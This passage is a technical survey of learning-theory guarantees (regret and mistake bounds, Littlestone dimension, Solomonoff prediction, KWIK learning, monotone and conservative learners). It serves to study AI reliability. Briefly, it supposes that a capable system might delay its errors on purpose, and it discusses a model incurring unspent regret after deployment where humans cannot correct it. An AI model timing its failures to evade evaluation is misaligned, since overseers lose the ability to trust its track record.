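Uniform regret bounds require that the agent can recover from its mistakes. Bartlett and Tewari (2009), in *REGAL*, note that regret guarantees are impossible for general Markov decision processes, because the agent may be in a state from which it cannot reach the best rewards. Dann and colleagues assume a reset after each episode, and Jaksch and colleagues assume a finite diameter. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018), in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, achieve regret of order √T when the reachable states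 are connected but the agent doesn't know which states those are. But they also prove that no algorithm can achieve logarithmic regret growth in this setting without first suffering linear regret for a number of steps exponential in the size of the problem. This is because the agent has to keep exploring to find out whether a state it has never reached is unreachable or only hard to reach.

A uniform bound applies only if the true environment is in the class. The bound for successive elimination, for example, covers only bandits that don't change. Suppose the algorithm runs on a bandit that swaps its arms at step one million. By then it has almost certainly dropped the arm that is about to become better, and it never tries that arm again, so it loses 1/3 per step forever. The drug program converges more slowly and has no uniform deadline over all possible swaps, but it does recover. Restricting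 the class gives a much better beginning if the true environment is in it, but may cause permanent failure otherwise.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* argues that a realistic agent should expect the true environment to lie outside its hypothesis class. To compute good policies, an agent usually needs hypotheses it can simulate, but the world contains processes too complex for it to simulate. Other agents make this worse, because if Alice simulates Bob while he is simulating her, she enters an infinite loop.

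Some regret bounds allow for a small mismatch between the environment and the nearest model by adding a loss per step proportional to the distance between them. Such a bound still limits early losses, but the agent may keep losing that extra amount at every step forever. The models also typically have to be approximately right in every state. This is a strong requirement because realistic approximations often fail outside a particular region.

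### Models that leave part of the world open

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) relaxes the requirement that one of the models be exactly true. Each model assigns to every action a set of probability distributions over outcomes. On each round, the outcome can come from any distribution in the set, and which one can depend on everything the agent has done so far. A model of a household robot's surroundings could predict how a cup will move and leave open what the people in the room will do. The bounds require that the class include at least one model whose sets always contain the distribution the outcome actually comes from.

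Regret is then measured against a different benchmark, the best reward the agent could guarantee if the environment always made the worst choice the model allows. Suppose that under a model, arm 1's average reward is at least 1/2 and arm 0's reward is unconstrained. The benchmark is 1/2 per step, even if arm 0 actually gives a higher reward. If several models in the class are true, the regret bound holds for the one with the highest benchmark.

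This covers bandits whose arms swap at an arbitrarily late step, but only with a low benchmark. If the arms give rewards of 2/3 and 1/3 and then swap, a model that is true both before and after the swap can guarantee no more than 1/3 from either arm. An agent that always pulls whichever arm is currently worse still meets that benchmark.

Their main theorem bounds the regret over T rounds by

$$2T\,\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon+\alpha+2T\delta,\qquad \varepsilon=\sqrt{\beta/T}.$$

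The coefficient dec measures how much reward an agent may have to give up while the models are still hard to tell apart. β limits the total prediction error, and α limits the agent's total overestimation of its rewards. Appel and Kosoy predict with a market in which each model bets against the current odds, an idea partly inspired by logical inductors. Because this market has finitely many bettors, the total error has an explicit bound, β = ln(2M/δ) for M models. For a million models and δ = 0.001, that is 21.4, however long the agent runs. Each round's error is a squared distance between 0 and 1, so with probability 99.9 per cent at most 214 rounds can have an expected error above 0.1. Over a million rounds, α is about 5,400 and 2Tδ is 2,000, while the remaining term depends on the problem.

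The class must still be finite or approximable by a finite one, and the interaction must still consist of separate rounds or episodes, so the framework doesn't cover an agent whose actions in the first episode can ruin all later ones. For tasks with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, Appel and Kosoy obtain a regret bound of order H√(S³AT) over T episodes, when the total reward at stake in an episode is at most 1. With 5 states, 3 actions and 10 steps, the bound is uninformative for about the first 37,500 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether any polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret of order √T in this setting.

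## Bounds on the number of mistakes, and when the mistakes come

Regret bounds of order √T grow for as long as the agent runs. Some prediction problems allow a stronger guarantee, a *mistake bound*, which caps the total number of errors over an infinite run, no matter when they occur.

In each round of such a problem, the learner sees an item, predicts its label (0 or 1) and then finds out the true label. An opponent chooses the items and can use the learner's earlier answers to do so. The only restriction is that at least one hypothesis in a known class must agree with all the true labels.

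Suppose the class contains 2²⁰ (1,048,576) hypotheses. The *halving algorithm* keeps a list of the hypotheses that agree with every label so far, and predicts whichever label most of them give. If the prediction is wrong, at least half of the hypotheses on the list were wrong too, and the algorithm deletes them. After 20 mistakes only the true hypothesis can be left, so the algorithm makes at most 20 mistakes. *Private PAC Learning May be Harder than Online Learning* (2024) notes that the bound for any finite class is the base-2 logarithm of the number of hypotheses.

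An explicit mistake bound rules out a long bad beginning. If the bound is 20, for example, a predictor that gets its first million answers wrong violates it in round 21. Knowing only that some finite bound exists is not enough to rule out a long bad beginning, as with PAC bounds.

### The exact optimum

The number of hypotheses is a crude measure of difficulty. Suppose each of the 2²⁰ hypotheses gives label 1 to a different single item and 0 to everything else. A learner that answers 0 until it is wrong makes at most one mistake, because that mistake reveals the item labeled 1. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) points out that the same bound holds with one such hypothesis for every real number, although the logarithm of the number of hypotheses is then infinite.

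The *Littlestone dimension* of a class measures the difficulty exactly. It is the largest number d for which a Littlestone tree of depth d exists. Such a tree is a plan for asking d questions in which both answers to each question are possible, whatever the earlier answers were. The opponent can therefore declare all d predictions wrong, so no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than d mistakes.

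Nick Littlestone also found a learner that never makes more than d mistakes, the *Standard Optimal Algorithm*. For each label, it computes the dimension of the hypotheses consistent with that label, and it predicts the label with the larger dimension. Every mistake then lowers the dimension of the surviving hypotheses by at least one. *When Is Inductive Inference Possible?* (Lu, 2023) gives the short proof. Suppose the dimension is 20, the prediction is wrong, and the surviving hypotheses still have dimension 20. Then the hypotheses consistent with the predicted label must also have had dimension 20. The opponent could therefore have asked the current question first and followed either answer with a 20-question plan, making a 21-question plan, which contradicts the assumption that the dimension was 20.

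Computing the dimension is hard in general, but some classes have a formula. Maass and Turán proved that for n rules of the form "label 1 for items 1 to i, label 0 after that", the dimension is log₂ n, rounded down. For 2²⁰ such rules it is 20, and binary search is optimal. Daga and Ramu (2026), in *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?*, proved an exact formula for rules that give label 1 to an interval. On a million points it gives 38 mistakes, and doubling the number of points adds about two, one for each end of the interval.

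The natural way to learn an interval is to answer 0 until the first 1 appears and then search for each end separately. Daga and Ramu showed that this is not quite optimal. On seven points, an opponent can force this method to make five mistakes, while their optimal learner makes at most four. When the items are random, however, the optimal learner makes more mistakes on average than the natural method.

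A learner can also lower its expected number of mistakes by tossing coins. If two hypotheses differ on one item, a deterministic learner may have to make one mistake, but a learner that guesses by coin toss makes only half a mistake on average. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (2023) shows that a randomised version of the Littlestone dimension gives the lowest possible expected number of mistakes.

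### Three guarantees of finitely many mistakes

If the Littlestone dimension is infinite, no mistake bound holds for the whole class. A learner may still make only finitely many mistakes in every run. Lu separates three guarantees, which differ in what the bound may depend on:

- *Uniform*: one number caps the mistakes for every true hypothesis and every sequence of items.
- *Non-uniform*: each hypothesis h has its own number m(h), which caps the mistakes on every sequence of items when h is true.
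- *Consistent*: the number of mistakes is finite for each combination of true hypothesis and sequence, but it may depend on both.

Suppose the true rule gives label 1 to every whole number above some unknown n. An opponent can force a mistake each time it halves the range of candidates, and a large enough starting range allows any number of halvings, so no uniform bound on mistakes exists. A learner that always guesses the smallest n that fits the labels so far makes at most n mistakes, because each mistake raises its guess by at least 1. This bound is non-uniform because it depends on n.

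Another learner answers 0 until its first mistake and then runs the halving algorithm on the remaining candidates. It is also consistent, because it makes finitely many mistakes in every run, but it has no bound on that number even for n = 3. If the opponent starts with the number 10³⁰⁰, the label 1 leaves 10³⁰⁰ candidates. The opponent can then force more than 990 further mistakes, and a larger first number would allow more.

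If the threshold can be any real number between 0 and 1, no learner is even consistent, because the opponent can keep narrowing the interval forever. Choosing the items at random does not solve the problem. The midpoint learner from the section on rates then has an expected error of about 1/(2n) after n items. These errors add up to about 7 expected mistakes in the first million rounds and 14 in the first trillion, and the sum grows without bound. A rate of 1/n is therefore compatible with infinitely many mistakes.

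### A bound that depends on the truth

Lu proved that a non-uniform bound is possible if and only if the class is a countable union of classes with finite Littlestone dimension, each of which therefore has a uniform bound. It is easy to see that this condition is necessary. If a learner has a bound m(h) for every hypothesis h, then for each n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, the hypotheses with m(h) = n form a subclass on which the same learner has the uniform bound n.

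For the other direction, Lu's algorithm works as follows:

1. Run a copy of the Standard Optimal Algorithm for each subclass.
2. Count the mistakes that each copy would have made so far.
3. Give copy n a score of n plus its mistakes.
4. Predict whatever the copy with the lowest score predicts.

Suppose the truth lies in subclass k, which has dimension d. Copy k never makes more than d mistakes, so its score never exceeds d + k. The algorithm therefore follows only copies numbered d + k or lower. It abandons each of them after at most d + k mistakes, so it makes at most (d + k)² mistakes in total.

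If each subclass is a single hypothesis, d is 0, and the bound for the 1,000th hypothesis is 1,000,000 mistakes. The algorithm is wasteful here because it does not discard a copy after one mistake, since a copy for a larger subclass might make several even if that subclass contains the true hypothesis. A weighted version of halving has a much lower bound. It gives hypothesis k the weight 1/(k(k+1)), so that the weights add up to 1, and predicts the label with more total weight among the surviving hypotheses. Each mistake removes at least half of the surviving weight. After 20 mistakes at most 1/1,048,576 would be left, but the 1,000th hypothesis alone weighs 1/1,001,000, so the learner makes at most 19 mistakes if that hypothesis is true. The bound still grows without limit along the list, and someone has to choose the order before the first round.

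Drawing the items at random does not relax Lu's condition. If some sequence of items makes a learner exceed its mistake bound, a distribution that gives each of those items a positive probability may produce that sequence by chance, so the bound fails with positive probability.

If no hypothesis in the class is right, the number of mistakes may have no finite bound, so Lu analyzes regret instead. For a class that meets the condition, a learner can keep its expected regret against each hypothesis to order √T, up to logarithmic factors. For any other class, no learner achieves order T^(1−ε) for any ε above 0.

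### Solomonoff's bound on total error

Ray Solomonoff's predictor, from the 1960s, applies the same weighting to computer programs. It predicts the next symbol of a sequence by averaging over all computable probability distributions. A distribution whose shortest program is K bits long gets a weight of 2^(−K). Solomonoff proved a bound on its total error in 1978, which Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, state as

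$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{x}\big(M(x\mid\text{past})-\mu(x\mid\text{past})\big)^2\Big]\;\le\;K(\mu)\ln 2.$$

Here M is the probability the predictor gives the next symbol x, μ is the true probability, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for μ. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the squared errors sum to at most 693 over all time. As *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) explains, an infinite sum of positive terms can be finite only if the terms tend to zero, so the predictions converge to the truth.

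For a sequence without randomness, the bound also limits the number of mistakes. The product of the probabilities the predictor gives the true symbols never falls below 2^(−K). Each time the predictor gives the true symbol a probability of one half or less, the product falls by at least half, so with K = 1,000 this can happen at most 1,000 times.

With random sequences, a finite sum of squared errors is not enough to bound the number of mistakes. If the error at step n is 1/n, the squared errors have a finite sum, but the errors themselves add up to infinity. Hutter proved in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* that if a predictor that knows the true distribution makes finitely many mistakes on average, Solomonoff's predictor does too.

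All these bounds are non-uniform, because K depends on the program that generates the data. The predictor is incomputable, and so is K, so no general method can calculate the bound on mistakes from that program.

### A budget without dates

Like a Uniform-PAC bound, a mistake bound does not limit when the errors occur. Suppose there are 2²⁰ rules, where rule i gives label 1 only to items 1 to i, and the opponent asks about item 1 a million times. Every rule gives item 1 the label 1, so the halving algorithm is right every time but eliminates no rules. The opponent then asks about item 524,289, on which the rules are evenly split, and keeps choosing items that split the remaining rules evenly. The algorithm gets 20 answers wrong in a row.

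The bound of 20 holds throughout, and the error rate over all 1,000,020 rounds is 0.002 per cent. An observer who judged the learner by its first million answers would have seen no mistakes. This can happen without anyone planning it if the hard cases turn up late, though a capable system might also delay its errors on purpose. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) note in *Knows What It Knows* that when an opponent selects the inputs, the last mistake can come arbitrarily late.

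The early record would be informative if the items were independent draws from one source, because hard items would then be as common during the test as afterwards. The average expected error over the first million rounds would be at most 20 in a million, or 0.002 per cent. If we froze the learner at a random one of those rounds, its probability of a mistake on a new item would have the same bound. Researchers use this step to turn mistake bounds into PAC bounds.

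Solomonoff's predictor can also make its worst mistake very late. Chernov and colleagues consider a sequence of l zeros followed by ones forever. If l is a typical hundred-digit number, which takes about 330 bits to describe, the predictor gives the first 1 a probability of only about 2^(−330), up to a constant factor. That one mistake accounts for nearly all the error the bound allows, and it comes after more than 10⁹⁹ correct predictions. The bound on total error therefore does not imply the *Treatise*'s claim that the predictor succeeds after "a relatively short initial segment". Chernov and colleagues acknowledge that the class of all computable distributions is too broad for useful statements about accuracy at a particular time.

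The bound on future error shrinks as the past reveals more about μ, the distribution that generates the symbols. After the predictor has seen l symbols, the expected future error is at most of order K(μ given the past) + K(l). The first term is the length of the shortest program for μ that can use the past symbols as input, and the second is the length of the shortest program for the number l. Suppose each symbol is a picture with 512 × 512 pixels in 24-bit colour, and the same picture appears forever. If the picture is random, Solomonoff's original bound is about 4.4 million (6.3 million bits times ln 2). After one picture, the remaining error is at most a constant, because the past now contains the whole picture. In the sequence with the late switch, by contrast, l zeros give no sign that the zeros are about to end, and the K(l) term covers the resulting error.

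### Regret left over from training

Wei Dai, who writes on AI alignment, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano discussed the same problem for regret bounds online. Christiano had proposed training a model on small subtasks and combining many calls to it to solve harder tasks, such as testing whether another model is robust. His plan relied on a regret bound relative to some model that does the subtasks well.

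Dai first suggested that such a bound might protect against changes in the data after deployment. If a learner has used up all the regret that a bound of order √T allows, it can lose only on the order of 1/√T per step from then on, whatever the data. With a bound of 100√T, that is 0.05 per step after a million steps of training. Christiano replied that using up the regret in training was extremely infeasible, because it would require knowing the exact bound and finding every possible mistake.

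Dai then asked what use the bound was. If the regret so far is 1,000 below the limit, the model could answer the next 1,000 questions wrongly without violating the bound. The better a learner has done in training, the more regret the bound still allows. With a bound of 100√T, a learner that has a regret of only 2,000 after a million steps could add 1 to its regret at every step for about the next 103,000 steps.

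Christiano accepted that 1,000 bad results in a row were possible, but argued that one could run the task 1,001 times, which would probably still be a tiny fraction of the training. A good average was enough for the robustness tests. If the tester fails 10 per cent of the time, 10 per cent of the tests are worthless, but this doesn't mean the tested model fails catastrophically on 10 per cent of its inputs.

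This answer works for tests that people can easily repeat before anything depends on the result. They also need to know an upper limit on the remaining regret to tell whether 1,001 runs are enough. The answer does not cover a deployed system whose next few answers have irreversible effects. Christiano had said earlier in the exchange that a system could perform arbitrarily badly after deployment until it received corrective data, and that getting such data would generally be impossible for catastrophic failures.

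Dai's last objection was that a model that learns from human feedback might incur the regret it had not yet incurred at any time after deployment, when humans could be far too slow to correct it. Developers would then have to accept a slower system or carry on without enough feedback. Christiano agreed that this could happen and said that it was true of any machine learning system, although an unaligned one could get its new data from the world. He was fairly optimistic that people could break questions down until the human part became very simple, or remove the human altogether, and he put the chance of this at over 50 per cent if the overall approach worked at all. If this failed, he was unsure whether any formal guarantee was possible.

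### Learners that announce what they don't know

Even if no one can predict when a learner will make errors, the learner might be able to say when it doesn't know the answer. Li and colleagues call this *KWIK* learning, for "knows what it knows". In each round, the learner either gives an answer or says "I don't know" and is then shown the correct answer, possibly with noise. With probability at least 1 − δ, every answer it gives must be within ε of the truth. There must also be a bound on the number of times it says "I don't know".

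For a finite class without noise, the learner can answer only when all surviving hypotheses agree and otherwise say "I don't know". Each time it says "I don't know", the correct answer eliminates at least one hypothesis. It therefore says this at most |H| − 1 times, where |H| is the number of hypotheses, and it never makes a mistake.

Li and colleagues give the example of a bar where one regular starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a certain peacemaker is there too. The owner wants to predict fights without knowing who the two are. With 20 regulars there are 380 possible pairs, so the owner says "I don't know" on at most 379 evenings. Memorising the outcome for every group of guests could take over a million such evenings. The halving algorithm would make at most eight mistakes, but it would not indicate which predictions might be wrong.

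In the example with a million easy questions, the KWIK learner answers all of them and then outputs "I don't know" for each of the 20 hard ones. These outputs come as late as the halving algorithm's mistakes, but the user can respond to each one, for example by consulting a mentor. *Reliable prediction* considers this approach for a system that predicts how a human would answer a question and should collect more data where its predictions are unreliable.

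If the opponent asks about the last item, then the one before it, and so on, each answer may eliminate only one of the 2²⁰ rules. A learner that is allowed no mistakes then says "I don't know" 1,048,575 times. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, showed that allowing a few mistakes greatly reduces this number. A learner allowed k mistakes needs to say "I don't know" at most (k+1)|H|^(1/(k+1)) times, where |H| is the number of rules.

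| Mistakes allowed | Most "I don't know" answers, for 2²⁰ hypotheses |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,575 |
| 1 | 2,048 |
| 3 | 128 |
| 4 | 80 |
| 9 | 40 |
| 20 | 0 |

With one mistake allowed, the learner says "I don't know" if at least 1,024 hypotheses disagree with the majority, and otherwise predicts what the majority predicts. Each "I don't know" eliminates at least 1,024 hypotheses, so the learner says it at most 1,024 times before making the mistake. The mistake leaves fewer than 1,024 hypotheses, which the learner can handle without further mistakes. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (2016) generalises the Littlestone dimension to find the optimal combined number of mistakes and abstentions.

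Learning takes more observations when they are noisy. The KWIK algorithm of Li and colleagues needs about 18,400 tosses to learn a biased coin's probability of heads to within 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence. Its estimate could still be outside that range, and the algorithm would give no warning.

A more serious weakness is that the accuracy guarantee holds only if the true hypothesis is in the KWIK learner's class. If it isn't, all surviving hypotheses may agree on a wrong answer, and the learner will then output that answer instead of "I don't know", with no sign that all its hypotheses are wrong. Li and colleagues require the bound on the number of "I don't know" outputs to hold even in this case, but not the accuracy guarantee.

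### When several labels are allowed

Appel and Kosoy's models leave part of the world open. Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, studies a simpler case, in which each hypothesis assigns a set of possible labels to each item. The laws of physics, for instance, limit how fast a car can accelerate but do not determine whether the driver will press the pedal. The learner also predicts a set, and it can go wrong in two ways:

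- An *overconfidence mistake* means that the observed label is not in the predicted set.
- An *underconfidence mistake* means that the predicted set includes a label that the true hypothesis rules out.

In ordinary prediction, the worst-case number of mistakes over N rounds either has a finite bound or equals N. Kosoy proved that ambiguous prediction adds a third possibility, in which the number grows roughly like √N. A modified Littlestone dimension gives the exact optimal mistake bound for any N. For a finite class, this dimension can be as high as |H| − 1 instead of log₂|H|, so a learner may make over a million mistakes on a class of 2²⁰ hypotheses instead of 20.

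In Kosoy's example, one special item always has label 1, and every other item can have label 0 or 1. The learner doesn't know which item is special. Suppose an item has appeared 500 times, always with label 1. If the item is special and the learner keeps predicting "0 or 1", the learner makes an underconfidence mistake every time. If the item is ordinary and the learner predicts "1 only", the next label may be 0, which would be an overconfidence mistake.

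With infinitely many items and a million rounds, the learner can wait until an item has shown label 1 a thousand times without a 0 before predicting "1 only". It then makes at most 1,000 underconfidence mistakes on the special item. To cause an overconfidence mistake on an ordinary item, the opponent must first present it a thousand times, so there are fewer than 1,000 of these mistakes and fewer than 2,000 in total. Kosoy's lower bound shows that an opponent can force any deterministic learner to make at least 1,000. Over an infinite run, the number of mistakes is unbounded, although their share of all rounds tends to zero.

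Underconfidence mistakes also can't be identified from the record. If an item has shown label 1 in all of its 999 appearances and the learner has predicted "0 or 1" each time, the learner has made 999 mistakes if the item is special and none if it is ordinary. Someone who knew the mistake bound and had the complete record could not work out how many more mistakes the bound allowed.

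## Guarantees that performance never gets worse

Under a mistake bound, a learner can make all its mistakes after any number of correct answers. *Monotone improvement*, a guarantee that performance does not fall from one update to the next, would rule out such late failures. Convergence does not imply monotone improvement, since many learners that approach the best attainable error get worse at some points on the way.

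### How more data can raise the error

The *nearest neighbour* rule gives a new item the label of the most similar item it has seen. Suppose half of all items lie at the middle of a line and a quarter at each end. Items at the ends always have label 0, and items in the middle have label 1 with probability 1/4. With one example, the rule gives every item that example's label, and its expected error is 14/64, or 21.9 per cent. With two examples, the expected error rises to 15/64, or 23.4 per cent.

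The second example increases the error in the middle, where the best guess is 0. With one example, the rule guesses 1 there with probability 1/8. With two, the probability rises to 3/16 because the examples are more likely to include a middle item, whose label the rule then copies. The error at the ends stays at 1/8.

Pestov (2022), in *A universally consistent learning rule with a universally monotone error*, explains how the problem arises in *partitioning rules*, another family of learners. These rules divide the items into cells and label each cell by a majority vote of its examples. If the cells are fixed, the expected error never rises. But the rule then cannot learn differences within a cell. To learn them, it has to split cells as data arrive, and a split can raise the error.

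Suppose 10 per cent of the items in a cell have label 1, all of them in its left half. With three examples, the vote goes to label 1 with probability 2.8 per cent, and the expected error is 12.2 per cent. The rule then splits the cell and uses three examples in each half, six in total. It is always correct in the right half. In the left half, where 20 per cent of items have label 1, the vote goes to 1 with probability 10.4 per cent, and the expected error is 26.2 per cent. The average over both halves is 13.1 per cent, so the error has risen even though the rule has twice as much data. The best label is 0 in both halves, so splitting the cell could not reduce the lowest achievable error. The split did remove the right half's zeros from the left half's vote, which made a wrong majority there more likely.

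### Splitting only mixed cells

In a 1996 textbook, Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi called a learning rule "smart" if its expected error never rises as the number of examples grows, whatever the distribution. They conjectured that no universally consistent rule is smart. Bousquet, Daniely and colleagues (2022) explain in *Monotone Learning* that this was plausible because a universally consistent rule has to consider ever more complex classifiers, which could easily make its error rise at times. The conjecture stood for 25 years, until Pestov constructed a universally consistent rule that is smart.

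Pestov's idea is that splitting a cell is risky only if almost all its labels are the same. In a cell where 30 per cent of items have label 1, a vote of three examples has an expected error of 38.6 per cent. If each new cell has at least five examples, the error after the split is at most 36.5 per cent, however the ones are spread over the new cells. If only 0.1 per cent of items have label 1, a vote of three examples already has an error of 0.1003 per cent, barely above the 0.1 per cent from always predicting the other label. To guarantee that no split increases the error, each new cell then needs about 13,000 examples, and this number grows without limit as the share of ones approaches zero.

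The rule therefore tests a cell before splitting it:

1. It uses one block of examples to measure the share of ones in each cell.
2. If this share lies between a threshold ε and 1 − ε, it splits the cell. Otherwise it leaves the cell whole.
3. It uses a separate block of examples for the new majority votes.

The threshold shrinks towards zero with each round, so the rule eventually splits every cell that really is mixed. A cell with only one label never needs a split. A nearly pure cell may look mixed by chance, but Pestov makes the blocks so large that the benefit of bigger votes outweighs the harm from such errors. Between rounds, the rule ignores new data and its predictions stay the same. Pestov concedes that the rule is too slow for practical use.

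### Making any learner monotone

Bousquet and colleagues proved a more general result: an efficient procedure can turn any classification algorithm with finitely many labels into a monotone one.

The procedure trains the algorithm on longer and longer stretches of data. It compares each new classifier with the current one on fresh examples, and switches if the new one does better by a clear margin. This alone does not guarantee that expected error never rises, because a worse classifier may win the comparison by chance, and even a tiny probability of switching to it raises the expected error.

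To make room for this loss, the procedure adds noise to its output. With two labels and a latest block of n examples, it acts as follows with probability 1/(2√n): it tosses a coin and outputs either the classifier or its exact opposite, which gives an average error of 1/2. Each block is four times as large as the one before. Going from a block of 10,000 examples to one of 40,000 cuts the probability of noise from 0.5 to 0.25 per cent. The probability of switching to a worse classifier is also at most 0.25 per cent, so the reduction in noise makes up for it. (The procedure also inverts a classifier that appears to be wrong more than half the time, since noise would improve such a classifier.)

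The procedure thus achieves monotonicity partly by making its early classifiers worse than necessary. It also discards a lot of data. With blocks of 1, 4, 16 examples and so on, it ignores everything between example 611,669 and example 2,446,676, so it doesn't improve over that stretch. With m examples, it does almost as well as the original algorithm would with somewhere between about m/30 and m examples, apart from an extra error of order √(log m/m). Bousquet and colleagues leave open whether a monotone learner can achieve the best possible rates.

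Some standard methods are monotone without any such procedure. One is the usual way of fitting a normal distribution, which chooses the parameters that make the data most probable. Viering, Mey and Loog asked in 2019 whether this method always improves with more data when the data really are normal. *On Learning-Curve Monotonicity for Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Sellke and Yin, 2025) proves that it does, and that each further example helps less than the one before. Variants of the language model GPT-5.2 Pro found the proofs, and Sellke and Yin checked them.

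Error here is the fitted distribution's average log loss on new data minus the true distribution's. For a single quantity with known mean and unknown variance, the expected error is infinite with one or two examples, 0.82 with three, 0.36 with four and 0.23 with five. For d quantities together, it is infinite for the first d + 1 examples. With a million quantities, the learning curve never rises, yet the expected error is infinite for the first 1,000,001 examples.

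### Small steps for agents

Agents face a further difficulty because changing their policy also changes which situations they meet. *Policy iteration* estimates how good each action is under the current policy, then switches to the action with the highest estimate in every state. This never makes the policy worse if the estimates are exact, but *On- and Off-Policy Monotonic Policy Improvement* (2017) notes that the policy can oscillate or degrade when they are approximate.

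*Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) gives the standard bound on how much one update can lower the value. If no estimate of a state's value is off by more than ε, the drop is at most 2γε/(1−γ). For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 1.98, which rules out no possible drop because values here lie between 0 and 1.

Their remedy, *conservative policy iteration*, moves only a little way towards the proposed policy π′. In each state, the new policy follows π′ with probability α and the old policy π otherwise. Let A be the average advantage of π′, meaning how much better its actions are than those of π in the states that π visits. Let ε now be the largest size of this advantage, positive or negative, in any single state. Kakade and Langford proved that

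$$\eta(\pi_{\text{new}})-\eta(\pi)\;\ge\;\frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\left(A-\frac{2\alpha\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma(1-\alpha)}\right),$$

where η is the expected value from a chosen distribution of starting states. The gain is proportional to α. The penalty, which covers the change in the states visited, shrinks like α² when α is small. If A is positive, a small enough step is therefore certain to help. With rewards of at most R, the choice α = (1−γ)A/4R guarantees a gain of at least A²/8R. For γ = 0.99, R = 1 and A = 0.1, the agent follows the new policy on one step in 4,000 and gains at least 0.00125.

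The algorithm has to estimate A from trial runs, and it stops when it can no longer find a clear advantage. With probability 1 − δ, every update improves η and there are at most 72R²/ε² updates, where ε is now the accuracy of the method that proposes new policies. For ε = 0.1, the limit is 7,200 updates. But with two actions and δ = 0.05, the proof requires about 360,000 trial runs before each update. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) tried the algorithm on a 4-by-4 grid and found that it would not have changed its policy once within the roughly 1,400 runs that their plots cover.

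The guarantee also requires that the agent can restart at will from a distribution of starting states, which the designer chooses to cover the environment fairly evenly. Kakade and Langford call this a much stronger assumption than having only "irreversible" experience. Each update improves the value from these chosen states, but the value from the state where the agent will really start may fall. Kakade and Langford note that an update cannot in general improve both. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* (2025) works on recovering guarantees of this kind for agents that approximate values instead of storing one for every state.

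### Staying above a known baseline

A company that already has an acceptable policy may care less about steady improvement than about never doing worse than it does now. The method of Thomas and colleagues lets the user set a performance floor and a probability δ, and it proposes a policy below that floor with probability at most δ.

The method evaluates a new policy with data from old ones. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of the ten actions in a recorded run, that run gets a weight of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's performance, but a few heavily weighted runs can dominate it, so the method computes a cautious lower bound. It uses a fifth of the data to pick one candidate policy and the rest to test it. If the lower bound is under the floor, the method returns "No Solution Found" and the old policy stays in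 place.

Mountain Car is a standard test in which an underpowered car has to get up a hill. The most cautious version never changed the policy with 50 runs of data, but found improvements with 900. The floor was the starting policy's estimated performance and δ was 5 per cent, but fewer than 0.6 per cent of the policies declared safe performed below it.

The 5 per cent applies to each update separately. The paper originally put the probability of at least one bad policy in k updates at no more than 2δ. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this to kδ. With δ = 0.05, the bound reaches 100 per cent after 20 updates, so someone who wants 95 per cent confidence over all 20 has to set δ to 0.0025. The method also assumes that the environment stays the same. When the bandit's arms swap, the policy that passed the test becomes the worse one.

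### Exploring on a budget

Testing on old data works only if the old policies sometimes took the actions in question. Otherwise the agent has to try them itself. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) limits the losses from these trials. In its example, a company wants to test new versions of its website but can't afford to lose more than 10 per cent of its revenue at any point.

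Arm 0 is the default, with a known average reward μ₀. At every step t, the expected rewards of the arms pulled so far must add up to at least (1−α)μ₀t. The amount by which they exceed this floor is the agent's *budget*.

With α = 0.1 and μ₀ = 0.5, the floor rises by 0.45 per step. Each default pull adds 0.05 to the budget, and pulling a worthless arm subtracts 0.45. Nine default pulls therefore offset one pull of a worthless arm.

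Conservative UCB picks the arm with the highest plausible average reward. Before pulling it, the algorithm calculates the budget using the lowest plausible values, counting an untried arm as zero. If the budget would become negative, it pulls the default instead. In the example, it tries its first new arm on step 10. With probability 1 − δ, it stays above the floor at every step, and the caution adds only a term of order K/(αμ₀) to its regret, up to logarithmic factors, for K new arms. Wu and colleagues proved that some added regret of this kind is unavoidable.

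This floor does exclude a long bad beginning, because the agent has to earn its budget first. But the budget keeps growing, and the floor allows the agent to spend it all at once:

| Default pulls so far | Budget | Worthless pulls in a row that the floor then permits |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.45 | 1 |
| 900 | 45 | 100 |
| 900,000 | 45,000 | 100,000 |

Conservative UCB would not waste its budget like this, because it soon drops an arm that looks bad. That protection comes from its regret bound, not from the floor.

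Requiring a minimum expected reward on every step closes this gap. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) requires each action's expected reward to be at least 1 − α times that of the baseline action, which here means at least 0.45. The agent can never pull an arm that might be worthless, so it must judge an action before trying it. In that paper, the reward is a fixed linear function of an action's known features, so the agent can estimate an untried action's reward from similar actions it has tried.

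### Plateaus of any length

Suppose a learner improves monotonically and converges to the optimum. We can build another learner that keeps the first one's initial policy for N extra updates and then continues as the first one did. This only adds N copies of the first term to the start of the performance sequence, so performance still never falls and has the same limit. The new learner could even use the worst available policy for those N updates, since switching from it to any other policy never lowers performance. Monotone improvement and convergence together therefore allow a bad beginning of any finite length, provided that the bad actions do no lasting damage.

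The bandit agent with a million bad pulls is an example, since its expected reward per step never falls and its forward-looking error never rises.

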